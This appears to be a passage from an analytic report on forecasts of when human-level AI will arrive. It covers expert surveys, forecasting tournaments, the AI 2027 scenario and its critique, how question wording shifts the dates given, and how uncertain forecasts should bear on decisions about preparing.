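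The same researchers gave a median date of 2098 for when all occupations could be automated, 56 years after their date for all tasks. Yet a machine that can do every task could presumably do every job. The date for occupations has moved even faster, from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023. However much of the gap is due to wording, people with a clear idea of when AI will arrive would not give answers half a century apart.

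Anyone who planned a career or a research programme around the researchers' 2022 median of 2060 learned a year later that the new median was 13 years earlier. If one year's news can shift a date that much, the date was never accurate to within a decade. Keeping to 2060 for consistency would not have made the researchers better forecasters, though, because a date can stay the same either when people understand the subject well or when they aren't paying attention.

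### Milestones that have come due

Forecasts of smaller achievements in AI can be scored. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock and colleagues founded, ran a forecasting tournament on long-term risks. One question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on short-range questions, gave a 2.3% chance that it would happen by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced systems that had solved enough of that year's problems for a gold medal.

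On the log score, the superforecasters' penalty is 5.4 bits and the experts' is 3.5, which means the experts gave the actual result nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Both groups were far too cautious. The superforecasters thought it was most likely to happen around 2035, and the experts around 2030. Some of them may have assumed that AI would have to meet stricter conditions than the companies faced, but both groups also underestimated progress on the tournament's other AI benchmarks.

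The superforecasters' habit of expecting slow change made their forecasts much less accurate here, although in the same tournament they were too optimistic about some climate technologies. Good judgement about the next year or two evidently doesn't guarantee good judgement about a field that is changing fast.

The institute also surveys a standing panel of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Portfolio reports that the panel's median member expects much less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories do. The median member still expects more than the public does. The experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the public expects 10%. That forecast can't be scored yet, but in 2026 the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This is only an early warning about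 the panel, because AI can improve on benchmarks well before people use it more at work.

Some forecasts from the 2023 survey by AI Impacts can soon be checked. Its respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing site from scratch, write a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's new one, and download and fine-tune a language model without help. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, they expected harder tasks to take much longer, with 22 years for proving theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals and 27 years for solving a problem such as those on the Millennium Prize list. AI has since advanced in mathematics much faster than those forecasts implied. The 27-year forecast also points to 2050, three years after the date by which respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming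 people at every task. The two forecasts can be reconciled, because machines could outperform people without solving a problem that no person has solved, but it seems more likely that respondents answered each question without thinking of the other.

Some forecasts have been too early. Elon Musk suggested in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, as reported in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. That date passed without agreement that this had happened. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in 2025 that systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" would exist by 2026 or 2027, a deadline that has not yet passed. Both men run companies that raise money on such expectations. In recent forecasts, surveyed researchers and superforecasters have mostly predicted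 specific abilities too late, while some prominent company leaders have predicted general ones too early.

### *AI 2027* and dates that move both ways

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI could automate its own development and become superintelligent within about three years. The scenario is unusually easy to check because it makes concrete claims about the months just after its publication.

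In early 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025. It judged that the quantities it could measure had moved at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and that most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, something the scenario placed two years ahead would take about three. An error of a year is small compared with the decades separating other forecasts. But the group graded its own work, and the early part of the scenario was easier to predict. Nothing in 2025 tested the later claim that AI research would speed itself up enormously.

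A physicist who writes under the name Titotal published a long critique of the model behind the dates. The model estimates when AI will become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job thirty times as fast and thirty times as cheaply. One of its two methods uses measurements by METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs. The method starts from a task length of 15 minutes, at a success rate of 80%. In one version of the model, the first doubling of task length takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

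Like von Foerster's formula, this curve reaches infinity on a definite date. The times form a geometric series, and

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

In the model, every task, however long, comes within reach of AI in less than four years, and the starting point hardly matters. Getting from 15 minutes to 250 hours, or about six weeks of work, takes ten doublings and 29 months. If AI could manage only 15 *nanoseconds* at the start, a level sixty billion times lower, it would need 46 doublings to reach 250 hours, but these would take under 45 months, only about 15 months longer. Titotal took such results as a sign that the model's date came from the assumed shape of the curve and not from the measurements. He also objected that the 10% was fixed, with no uncertainty range, although the result depends heavily on it.

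The blogger Zvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, conceded several of these points. He agreed that the parameters needed more uncertainty, but noted that this makes both earlier and later dates more likely. The group had argued that companies now release models sooner after training them, and he accepted that this was a reason to expect slower progress, not faster. He thought the nanosecond test exposed a real flaw, but one outside the range the group built the model for. Machines that can work for only nanoseconds don't speed up research, so the acceleration should not begin until AI can handle tasks of at least several minutes.

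Zvi defended the accelerating curve by arguing that someone who can keep a project going for a year has already solved most of the problems of keeping one going for ten, so later doublings should be easier. Titotal doubted this for AI, because there are many tutorials for short tasks and few for long ones. Zvi also accused him of holding a forecast to the standards of a physics model. He argued that people have to make decisions about AI anyway, and that nobody had offered a more careful forecast to use instead.

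That last argument justifies publishing such a model, but it gives little reason to believe the model's date. Titotal's criticism shows that the forecast depends mainly on a judgement about whether progress will accelerate, and that the simulations make this judgement look more precise than it is. It doesn't show that superhuman coders are far off. The group accepted much of the criticism and revised the model, which moved its estimates somewhat later. According to Zvi, Kokotajlo's own median had meanwhile moved from 2027 to 2028.

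Forecasters on Metaculus have also changed direction. Their median date for the first general AI system fell from the early 2050s at the beginning of 2022 to about 2031 by the end of 2024. It then moved back to about 2033 during 2025 and has stayed in the early 2030s since. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) likewise puts the central estimates of prediction markets and of models based on computing power in the 2030s. Movement in both directions is mildly reassuring, since forecasters who respond to evidence should sometimes move their dates later. The large early fall matters more, because forecasters whose median moved about twenty years earlier in three years can hardly have known the date in 2022.

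### Why decade-scale dates remain weakly supported

Human-level AI has not arrived, so no forecast of its arrival date has yet been proved right. Michie's respondents were right that it would take more than fifty years, and Vinge was wrong that it would arrive within thirty, but both results show only that it had not arrived by a given date. A forecaster can do well on every earlier milestone and still be wrong about the final date. Kurzweil's chess forecast succeeded in 1997, but that gave no indication of when machines would match people at everything else. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, participants' accuracy on questions that had come due was unrelated to how dangerous they expected the coming century to be, so the results could not be used to determine whose long-term forecasts to trust.

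Agreement between methods is also weaker support than it seems, because the methods are not independent. Roodman's growth model and the 2023 survey both gave 2047, and Cotra's calculation gave 2052. But forecasters read one another's work, and someone whose model gives 2300 is likely to look harder for mistakes than someone whose model gives 2050. Cotra had to choose weights for estimates that differed by a factor of 10^17, and other weights would also have been defensible. The agreement has not lasted, since survey respondents have moved to 2042 and Metaculus forecasters to the early 2030s.

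The 2024 survey's median was 18 years ahead, which is uncomfortably similar to the older record. Armstrong and Sotala found that a third of all predictions, whether by experts or by amateurs, were 16 to 25 years ahead. The steady shortening from 45 years suggests that researchers may have arrived at this distance because of what AI can now do. Someone in 1965 or 1985 could also have pointed to recent successes, but AI now performs many tasks that earlier forecasters considered decades away. This is a better reason for a short horizon than any that forecasters had in those years, though it doesn't show how much is left to do.

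The 2023 respondents gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance that they would by 2047. If 2027 ends without such machines, the respondents' penalty will be only 0.15 bits. A serious test will have to wait until 2047. If the machines arrive by then, the result will favour the respondents by about 28 to 1 over forecaster A, who would have given a 1.8% chance of their arrival in those 24 years. If they don't, it will favour A by only 2 to 1.

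## How AI timelines are framed and used today

The 2047 date depends a good deal on how AI Impacts asked the question. In the same 2023 survey, other randomly chosen groups of researchers gave median dates of 2040, 2057 and 2116 for the same event or a very similar one.

### Two effects of wording

AI Impacts asks some respondents when machines will be able to do every task ("high-level machine intelligence") and others when machines will be able to do every job ("full automation of labour"). Both definitions concern whether automation is feasible, not whether it is adopted, and both exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

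The gap between the date when respondents expected machines to be able to do every task and the date when they expected full automation of labour was 69 years in the 2023 survey and 56 years in the latest one. In 2023, the 1,714 people who answered about tasks gave 2047, which was 24 years away, and the 774 who answered about occupations gave 2116, which was 93 years away. In the 2016 survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the answers were 45 years for tasks and 122 years for full automation of labour. The gap is much smaller for the near future. In 2023, respondents gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task by 2027 and a 10% chance of full automation by 2037.

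*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* offers possible reasons for the gap but doesn't choose between them. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. People who answered about occupations had also just given dates for four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and named a job they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking about a surgeon's work in detail may make full automation seem further off. The paper's preprint adds that people may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".

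AI Impacts also varies the form of the answer. Half of the respondents see three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and say how many years each will take to reach. The other half see three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and give the probability of arrival by each. The answers given in years put a 50% chance of machines that can do every task 17 years away, while the answers given as probabilities put it 34 years away. Mentioning 50 years may make so long a wait seem reasonable. The researchers don't know which form gives better forecasts, so they weight both equally.

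This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The shift was still real, because both surveys used both forms, and even the later of the two 2023 answers was sooner than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years.

To turn the answers into a single date, the researchers fit a curve to each person's three answers and average the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both steps involve judgement. When someone wrote "never" or "infinity", the researchers entered 100 million years, and they found that the exact figure made no difference to their results. The median is therefore robust to this choice, but the published date would also hardly change if everyone who answered "never" had answered "in five thousand years".

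Polls that offer only a few possible answers provide even less information. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) describes a poll that gave Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) four options for when superintelligence would arrive. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. It would be accurate to report either that 92.5% didn't expect superintelligence within 25 years or that 75% expected it to arrive eventually. As in Michie's 1973 survey, the most popular answer could mean decades or millennia.

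### Dates with a condition attached

In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave 2050 as its median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming it arrives before 2100. A headline such as "experts expect AGI in 2050" omits that condition, so readers can't tell how likely the panel thought AGI was to arrive this century.

If a forecaster gives an 80% chance of arrival before 2100, and a median date of 2050 assuming it happens by then, the chance of arrival by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%. If the chance of arrival before 2100 is only 30%, with the same median, the chance by 2050 is 15%, and the forecaster's overall median could be in the year 5000.

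The hypothetical forecasters A and B, whose medians are 3,000 and 50 years, show how much the condition can conceal. (The calculations with A and B in this section are this report's own.)

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait | 3,000 years | 50 years |
| Chance of arrival before 2100, as of 2026 | 5% | 63% |
| Median date if it arrives before 2100 | 2061 | 2055 |

A and B disagree on almost every important point, but their conditional dates are only six years apart. This is because the condition excludes the 95% of A's probability that falls after 2100, where most of their disagreement lay.

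The 2047 date for machines that can do every task also assumes that nothing seriously disrupts science. Someone who accepts the 50% chance of arrival by then, but sees a 20% chance of a disruption that would prevent it, should lower the overall probability to 40%.

Forecasts give yet another impression when the question is about AI's effects rather than when AGI will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the institute's median expert expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. That view is consistent with thinking AGI is a long way off.

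### From centuries to a decade or two

In 2009 a long AI timeline could mean a few thousand years, as in Aaronson's estimate, and in 2012 Hanson still thought AI might take a great many centuries. By 2025 people were using "long timelines" to mean ten or twenty years. In her newsletter *Rising Tide*, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner (2025) called these timelines "crazy short" and argued that the prospect of human-level AI in the 2030s should be jarring.

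Toner recalls that as late as 2016 someone wrote 8,500 words defending the claim that advanced AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines thought it might come within their lifetimes, perhaps in as little as 10 or 20 years, and wanted to start preparing. Their opponents saw no evidence that it would come within about 30 years, and wanted to work on the problems of existing systems, such as bias and surveillance. Toner thinks this was a sensible disagreement, whoever was right. But if a supposedly distant date is only 10 or 20 years away, it no longer supports the old conclusion that preparing would be a waste of time.

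Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, is now a standard example of someone with long timelines. His median estimate for the full automation of remote work is 2045, about twenty years from when he made it, and he has said that most people in the world would consider that aggressive. That date falls early in the range of "one to ten decades" that Yudkowsky gave in 2009.

One reader of Toner's essay objected that timelines had become short only among people she knew in technology. Two months earlier, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them. They laughed, and one replied, "not in our lifetimes." The reader acknowledged that the physicists might not know what the latest AI could do, but thought that people in technology might also underestimate how hard physics is. The objection has some merit. The change in vocabulary shows how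 opinion moved among people who follow AI closely, but it isn't independent evidence that they are right.

Many researchers also doubt that current methods will ever produce AGI. Another reader of Toner inferred longer timelines from a survey in a 2025 AAAI report, in which 76% of AI researchers did not believe that current approaches would get there. But a researcher can reject current methods and still expect another one to work fairly soon. Turing Award winners Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton have both strongly criticised the reliance on large language models, and each has his own programme for reaching human-level AI. In 2024 LeCun said that his would take "at least a decade and probably much more", while Sutton gave a 25% chance that people would understand intelligence by 2030. Neither answer is close to a forecast of millennia, which would require believing that the alternatives will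 fail too.

### Broad timelines

Toby Ord, who objected to MacAskill's prior, thinks most people shouldn't choose between short and long timelines. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), he argued that when experts persistently disagree, people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates. Anyone who insists on a narrow range has to be nearly certain that equally well-informed people are wrong, even though those people turn out to be closer to the truth about half the time.

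Ord also points out that the experts' own distributions are wide. Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* is known for very short timelines. His most likely year for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Divided by American presidential terms, his distribution gives 28% to the present term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to all later ones. On these estimates, a government that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being unprepared.

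Ord forecasts when there will be AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours, and that doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years. He gave the same median in an interview recorded in July 2026, where he said that the best short answer to when it will arrive is "we don't know", and that he couldn't rule out nine months.

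The argument from disagreement is a good reason not to trust one's own favourite date, and if Aaronson had applied it in 2009, he would have given Yudkowsky's view substantial weight. But like reciprocal scoring, it can't correct an error that most experts share, such as their doubts about neural networks at the time.

Ord warns ministers not to treat wide uncertainty about AI timelines as permission to pick whichever date suits them. If a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, the mayor of a nearby town can't plan as though it won't erupt just because experts also find that outcome credible. Ord thinks governments should do much more to hedge against the early arrival of advanced AI, when the world would be least prepared.

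Ord thinks people who already work on the risks of AI may be planning too much around its arriving soon. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, different companies may be in the lead, the balance of power between the United States and China may have shifted, and the public may feel much more strongly about AI, so plans that depend on today's circumstances could fail. A later arrival also makes projects that take years, such as founding a research field or training students, more attractive. A book needs about five years to have a real effect, and Ord gives AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi likewise complains that people trying to reduce existential risk put too much emphasis on plans that help only if AGI arrives within ten years.

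One reader of Ord's essay accepted its wide distribution of arrival dates but argued that most people should still focus on early arrival. He gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years, and 50% within five. He thought effort achieves more if AI comes soon, because fewer people are preparing for that case, the danger is greater, and planning is easier when the world has changed little. He also expected work aimed at early arrival to remain useful if AI came late, more so than work aimed at late arrival would be if AI came early. Another reader doubted that such work is harmless, because AI companies use the same reasoning to justify moving quickly.

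Suppose someone must choose between a project that helps only if AI arrives within five years and one that helps only if it arrives later. If the chance of early arrival is 20%, as Ord estimates, the first project must achieve more than four times as much as the second when it succeeds to be the better choice. If the chance is 50%, it only has to achieve more than the second. Ord and his critic therefore disagree about both the date and how much more people can achieve if AI arrives early, which nobody has measured.

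Ord's "we don't know" sounds like Aaronson's uncertainty "in the exponent", and his range is also wide. From 3 to 100 years is a factor of about 33, which falls between Aaronson's narrower and looser ranges. But Ord puts far more probability on the near term than forecaster A does. He gives a 50% chance to the twelve years before 2038, whereas forecaster A gives them 0.8%. Ord leaves about a 10% chance of a wait of more than a century, so "it could be thousands of years" is compatible with his view as a possibility, but not as a median.

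### Has AI research begun to speed itself up?

In 2026 much of the argument has moved from when human-level AI will arrive to whether AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI. That question is about the present, so people can look for evidence now. The answer also affects the arrival date more than the amount of remaining work does.

Suppose that human-level AI needs 3,000 years of research at today's pace. If AI triples the pace once, the wait is still 1,000 years. But if the pace triples every two years, the first two years produce two years' worth of research at today's pace, the next two produce six, the next two eighteen, and so on. At that rate, 3,000 years' worth would take a little over 14 years, and 30 years' worth would take about six. A steady feedback loop would therefore reduce a hundredfold disagreement about how much research remains to a difference of about eight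 years in the forecast date. No such loop can continue forever, but this one would only have to last for seven triplings.

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The researchers agreed that AI could come to improve itself recursively, though Field and colleagues wrote that it had not yet been able to. Twenty of the researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees disagreed about when recursive improvement would happen, and university researchers were more sceptical about explosive growth than company researchers. Company researchers see unreleased systems, which may make them better informed, but they also work among people who expect rapid progress.

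The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the evidence mixed on whether AI progress will accelerate. It warns that decades of progress could happen in years if each advance that speeds up AI research also makes the next advance easier. But it also notes that researchers face ambiguous goals and need a long time to find out whether a new algorithm has improved a model. In a pilot study it describes, forecasters estimated the chance that, within the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The estimate rose to 18% on the assumption that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. This must be the superforecasters' estimate, since the experts started above it, so the assumption more than doubled the more sceptical group's probability.

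Ord gave a further reason for doubt in his July interview. AI already helps with coding and simple experiments, but coding may not be what holds research back. People also have to invent new architectures and decide which experiments are worth running, and he thought AI had not yet shown it could do these things. He considered an intelligence explosion credible but not probable.

Evidence of such a speed-up would also help to estimate the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence, which Yudkowsky and Aaronson left vague. In the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, the median respondent gave about even odds that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. The median respondent also gave a 10% chance that AI vastly better than people at every profession would exist 2 years after machines could do every task, and a 60% chance that it would exist after 30 years. Astral Codex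 Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a shorter but still very uncertain gap, with a 25% chance of less than 2 years, 50% of less than 10 and 75% of less than 50. It measures the gap to an AI that, given its own laboratories and factories, could produce a century of technological progress in a year.

Outsiders may learn late that a feedback loop has started. One of the concerns that Field and colleagues heard most often was that progress could speed up out of public view. A forecaster who relies on published results could then keep extending the old trend after it had stopped holding.

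### When a forecast changes a decision

Suppose preparing for human-level AI pays back 50 times its cost if the AI arrives within 20 years, and nothing otherwise. Preparing is worthwhile if the probability of arrival in that time is above 1/50, or 2%. Forecaster A, who puts the probability at 1.5%, would not prepare, but forecaster B, who puts it at 21%, would.

| | Chance within 20 years | Expected return on $1 | Decision |
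|---|---|---|---|
| A (median 3,000 years, spread of a factor of 10) | 1.5% | $0.74 | Decline |
| A with a spread of a factor of 12 | 2.2% | $1.09 | Prepare |
| A with half the original spread | 0.0007% | $0.0003 | Decline |
| B (median 50 years) | 21% | $10.65 | Prepare |

A's decision is very sensitive to the spread. If the standard deviation grows from a factor of 10 to a factor of 12, the median stays at 3,000 years and the middle two-thirds of the distribution widens from 300–30,000 years to 250–36,000. Hardly anyone could say which range better describes their beliefs, but the wider one leads A to prepare. A would also prepare after giving B's view a 3% chance of being right, because that raises A's probability to 2.1%. But with half the original spread, the benefit of preparing would have to be about 150,000 times its cost.

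This partly answers the complaint that a forecast of thousands of years makes no difference to anyone's choices. The median alone doesn't determine a choice, since A can keep the same median and choose either way, but the whole distribution can affect it. A and B choose differently when the payback is between about 5 and 68 times the cost. Below that range neither prepares, and above it both do.

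People who think that the stakes are enormous can therefore agree on what to do without agreeing on a date. *Enough about AI timelines*, by the leader of the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that most changes to timelines don't matter to someone with a strong plan, in this case an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives no date. According to the page, AI might take another ten years or a breakthrough might come tomorrow, and humanity should react soon in either case. This is reasonable for someone like B, whose probability is well above the threshold. A change from 21% to 15% wouldn't alter B's decision, though a change of half a percentage point would alter A's.

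The example also assumes that A has to decide now. If preparing took two years and signs of AI appeared ten years ahead, A could decline today and start preparing when they appeared. In 2009 Aaronson expected plenty of warning. Ord thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to go away until events are so close that only hurried measures are possible. If he is right, A has to decide now, using a probability that nobody can estimate to within half a percentage point.
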